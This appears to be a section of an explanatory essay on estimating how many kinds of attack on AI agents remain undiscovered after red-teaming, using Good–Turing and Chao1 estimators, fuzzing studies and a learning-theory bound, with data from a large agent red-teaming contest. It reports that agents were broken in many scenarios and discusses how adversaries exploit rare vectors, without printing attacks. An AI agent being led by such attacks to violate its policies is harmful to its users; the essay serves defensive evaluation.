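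### Why a large crowd can still miss vectors

Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The other 24 may still be vulnerable, because the 12,000 attempts on Opus amount to only about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. By the replay formula, 324 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.9 percent, which is higher than the model's average.

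The contest also showed no sign of running out of attacks. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. But this doesn't show that participants kept finding new kinds of attack, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. A participant could change one word in a working attack and have it counted as another success.

Much of the searching also depended on a few people. The organisers grouped nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five clusters. The largest contained 63 successful attacks by one participant, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the other four clusters also came from a single participant each. Without the participant behind the largest cluster, the other 463 might have missed those attacks, and the number of attempts would not have shown that anything was missing.

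According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, one problem evaluators still face is covering the enormous space of possible attacks in ordinary language. More participants help, but a contest's record doesn't directly show how much of that space they left unexplored. The number of attacks that turned up only once can provide an indirect estimate.

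### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes two well-known versions, one about animal species and the other about words that Shakespeare knew but never used in his surviving works. In both, the number of species or words seen only once or twice helps estimate how many were not seen at all.

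Suppose a tester makes $n$ attempts and sorts the results into kinds. Let $f_1$ be the number of kinds seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability, meaning the chance that the next attempt will show a kind not seen before, is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ attempts are of a kind that appears in no other attempt. Each of these would have been a discovery if it had come last, so their share, $f_1/n$, estimates the chance that the next attempt will be a discovery.

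I. J. Good published the Good–Turing method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). Later work proved that the method performs nearly as well as one with prior information about the true probabilities.

The number of unseen kinds is a separate question. Anne Chao's 1984 estimate, known as Chao1, is

$$\hat f_0=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

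This is a lower bound. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are

$$F_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n,\quad F_1=n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\quad F_2=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to these sums, gives

$$F_0\ge\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{F_1^2}{2F_2}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all kinds are equally likely. Otherwise the true expected number is higher. Since a tester has to use observed counts in place of expected ones, an individual estimate can still be too high by chance.

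#### A worked case

Consider an invented test of an agent with 10,000 attempts, in which 12 kinds of attack appear once and 5 appear twice. The missing probability is $12/10{,}000=0.12$ percent. The estimated number of unseen kinds is

$$0.9999\times\frac{12^2}{2\times5}\approx14.4.$$

Both figures can be right because the unseen kinds are rare. If 14.4 kinds have a combined probability of 0.12 percent per attempt, each has on average about a 1 in 12,000 chance of appearing. Thirty-three kinds that rare would produce almost exactly these results. In 10,000 attempts, about 12 of them would be expected to appear once, 5 twice and 2 more often, leaving 14 unseen.

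Neither estimate can rule out many more kinds. A thousand more, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing probability and would almost certainly not appear in the test.

The missing probability is most useful for predicting how often an unseen kind of failure will occur under the same conditions as the test. At 0.12 percent, that is about once in 830 attempts. But an adversary who finds one unseen kind can use it every time, however rare it was under test conditions. The number of unseen kinds is therefore more relevant against an adversary, since each can still be exploited after the developer has fixed everything on the list.

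The tester's effort gives little protection against an attacker with the same tools. If the 14 unseen kinds are equally likely, an attacker who repeats the test with 10,000 new attempts will find about eight of them on average.

### Software testing as species discovery

A fuzzer tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal in a survey and each behaviour it triggers as a species. A behaviour might be the path an input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashes. Testers can then use estimates from ecology to decide when to stop.

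In Böhme's main example, the popular fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. The table shows how the estimates changed. The totals in the first two rows come from putting his counts into Chao's formula.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
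| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that an input would reveal a new path fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after 24 hours. A tester judging by the time since the last discovery would have concluded that new paths had become more likely, because the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding one at the 12-hour mark but only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

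Chao's formula did less well. At 24 hours it estimated coverage at about 98 percent, and Böhme suggests that the tester should probably stop at that point. The estimate implied that about 107 paths remained, but the fuzzer found around 300 more in the following six days. The 12-hour estimate had been too high compared with the one at the end of the week. Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate with more inputs.

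Even an accurate total covers only what the fuzzer can produce from its starting files and its ways of changing them. Böhme says the statistical claims hold only within this search space. If a search for agent vulnerabilities never generates a certain tool call, its missing probability can be near zero while every attack that needs that call remains unseen.

### The cost of each new discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries increase with computing power, using nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They found that the number of additional vulnerabilities grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of machines, so each new vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines by some factor.

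Their probability model explains why. The expected number of kinds found after $n$ attempts is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

A kind with probability $p_i$ usually appears after about $1/p_i$ attempts. If the kinds have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, each discovery takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before. Real programs don't have such regular probabilities, but a wide spread of rare behaviours produces a similar curve.

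Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes far fewer resources. In their analysis, 512 machines would find in less than a minute what one machine found in about six hours. However, this result follows directly from their method. They didn't run the extra machines, but divided the recorded times by the number of machines and assumed that the machines could share results without delay. They point out that more resources would be needed in practice.

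The paper applies the logarithmic rule to an attacker. Suppose a company finds no more bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five with 100 times as many and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines again would find at most about five more. For an attacker with only twice the company's machines, the paper puts the chance of finding another bug at 15 percent or less. This seems too low. If a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, the logarithmic rule gives an average of

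$$5\times\frac{\log2}{\log100}\approx0.75$$

for a doubling, so the company has less of a safety margin than the example suggests.

The curve can also turn upward again. AFL's coverage of one library for reading XML files increased unexpectedly after a slower phase. Böhme and Falk continued the run for three months and found two phases with different rates of discovery. A tester who stopped during the first phase would have predicted too few discoveries, which is another reason to distrust a plateau like the one in the Go-Explore study.

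### When the search adapts to its results

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that the chance of finding each kind of vulnerability stays the same throughout the test. Most practical searches break this assumption deliberately. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them, quality-diversity search modifies the traces in its archive, and contestants reuse what has worked.

For the toy agent, a random trace of length 3 has a 1 in 64 chance of being `rsp`. Once an archive holds `rsw`, replacing one randomly chosen action in that trace with a different random action has a 1 in 9 chance of producing `rsp`. An estimate based on the earlier random draws would therefore understate the chance that the next attempt finds the violation.

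Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk for fuzzers that learn from coverage. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. They propose two classes of estimates that account for the changing probabilities.

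Böhme's earlier results show the problem. After ten minutes of fuzzing, the tests had run 70.5 percent of the image library's statements, and the extrapolation predicted 71.7 percent at fifteen minutes. The true figure was 83.3 percent, because AFL had adapted and reached new code.

Repetition can also lower the estimated missing probability without teaching the tester anything about rare attacks. In the invented case, suppose the tester adds 90,000 attempts that only reword common attacks already on the list. The estimated missing probability drops from 0.12 percent to 0.012 percent, while the estimated number of unseen kinds stays at 14.

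Contest data have both problems, because participants often repeated a working attack and improved with practice. Zou and colleagues warn that OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, which may have raised the measured success rate of attacks against it. A Good–Turing estimate based on all 1.8 million attempts would therefore be hard to interpret, even if someone sorted the successful attacks by type.

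### A limit calculated before testing

Species estimates need test results, but *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calculates in advance how many random tests are enough to describe which parts of a program the tests can reach.

Over a given source of test inputs, each block of code runs always, never or sometimes. With $N$ blocks, there are at most $|H|=3^N$ possible descriptions of the program. Suppose one description is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of tests. By the same reasoning as in the replay formula, it agrees with all $m$ random tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The chance that any such description survives is therefore at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough that

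$$m\ge\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

Their example is a short program that decides whether three whole numbers between 1 and 10 can be the sides of a triangle and, if so, which type. It has 16 blocks of code, so $|H|=3^{16}=43{,}046{,}721$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the formula gives 199 tests. A description consistent with all 199 has at least a 90 percent probability of being wrong on no more than 10 percent of further tests.

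The guarantee can hold even when the tests miss an entire block. One block runs only if all three sides are equal, which happens in 1 percent of cases, and the 112th test was the first to reach it. If the sides ranged from 1 to 100, the chance would fall to 0.01 percent, and 199 tests would have only a 2 percent chance of reaching the block. The formula would still require 199 tests, because a description in which the block never runs would be wrong on only one test in 10,000.

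Walkinshaw and colleagues tested the method on 7,198 units of Java code and a simulated self-driving car. To use it on an agent, a tester would first need a list of possible attack vectors to replace the blocks of code. With 100 vectors, an allowed error of 0.1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the tester would need about 113,000 random tests. The result would not cover vectors missing from the list. It would also apply only to attempts from the same fixed source, whereas an attacker can concentrate on the cases that source rarely produces.

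### Estimates for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar give a worked example with a language model in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026).

The study took 15 answers that an open language model gave to the same factual question and sorted them by meaning. One meaning appeared eight times, two appeared twice each, and three appeared once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer has a new meaning is the number of meanings seen once divided by the number of answers, or $3/15=20$ percent. In the study's model of the full range of answers, the true chance is 21 percent, split equally among 21 unseen meanings.

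Chao's formula, without the small correction for sample size, gives $3^2/(2\times2)=2.25$ unseen meanings, far below the 21 in the model. This is correct as a lower bound, but as an estimate of the actual number it is about nine times too low.

Both estimates also depend heavily on a few rare answers. Suppose just one of the eight common answers had been different.

| Replacement for one common answer | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing probability | Unseen meanings, by Chao |
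|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 20% | 2.25 |
| A second copy of a meaning seen once | 2 | 3 | 13% | 0.67 |
| An entirely new meaning | 4 | 2 | 27% | 4 |

Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the missing probability towards 50 percent, and moves it further when meanings seen once make up more of the sample. In their example, it raises the probability from 20 to 20.4 percent. Across 360 experiments with artificial data and word counts, they report more stable results in small samples with many rare items. On artificial data, though, the corrected missing probability was about as good as the plain Good–Turing estimate.

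These studies don't estimate how many kinds of attack on an agent remain unseen. The clusters from the later contest allow a rough attempt, if each participant counts as one observation. Four clusters had one contributor, none had two, and one had nine. Since $f_2$ is zero, Chao's formula would divide by zero, so statisticians use a modified version:

$$\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}=\frac{4\times3}{2}=6.$$

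This suggests that the participants missed at least six clusters. The Good–Turing calculation gives $4/464$ new clusters per additional participant, or about one for every 116 people.

The figures are very uncertain. The organisers searched for clusters in a benchmark that held only a sample of the successful attacks, so a cluster with one visible contributor may have had several, which would make the estimate too high. If just one of the four single-contributor clusters had a second contributor, the estimate would fall from 6 to 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because participants shared knowledge of familiar techniques, which may have left less familiar ones unexplored.
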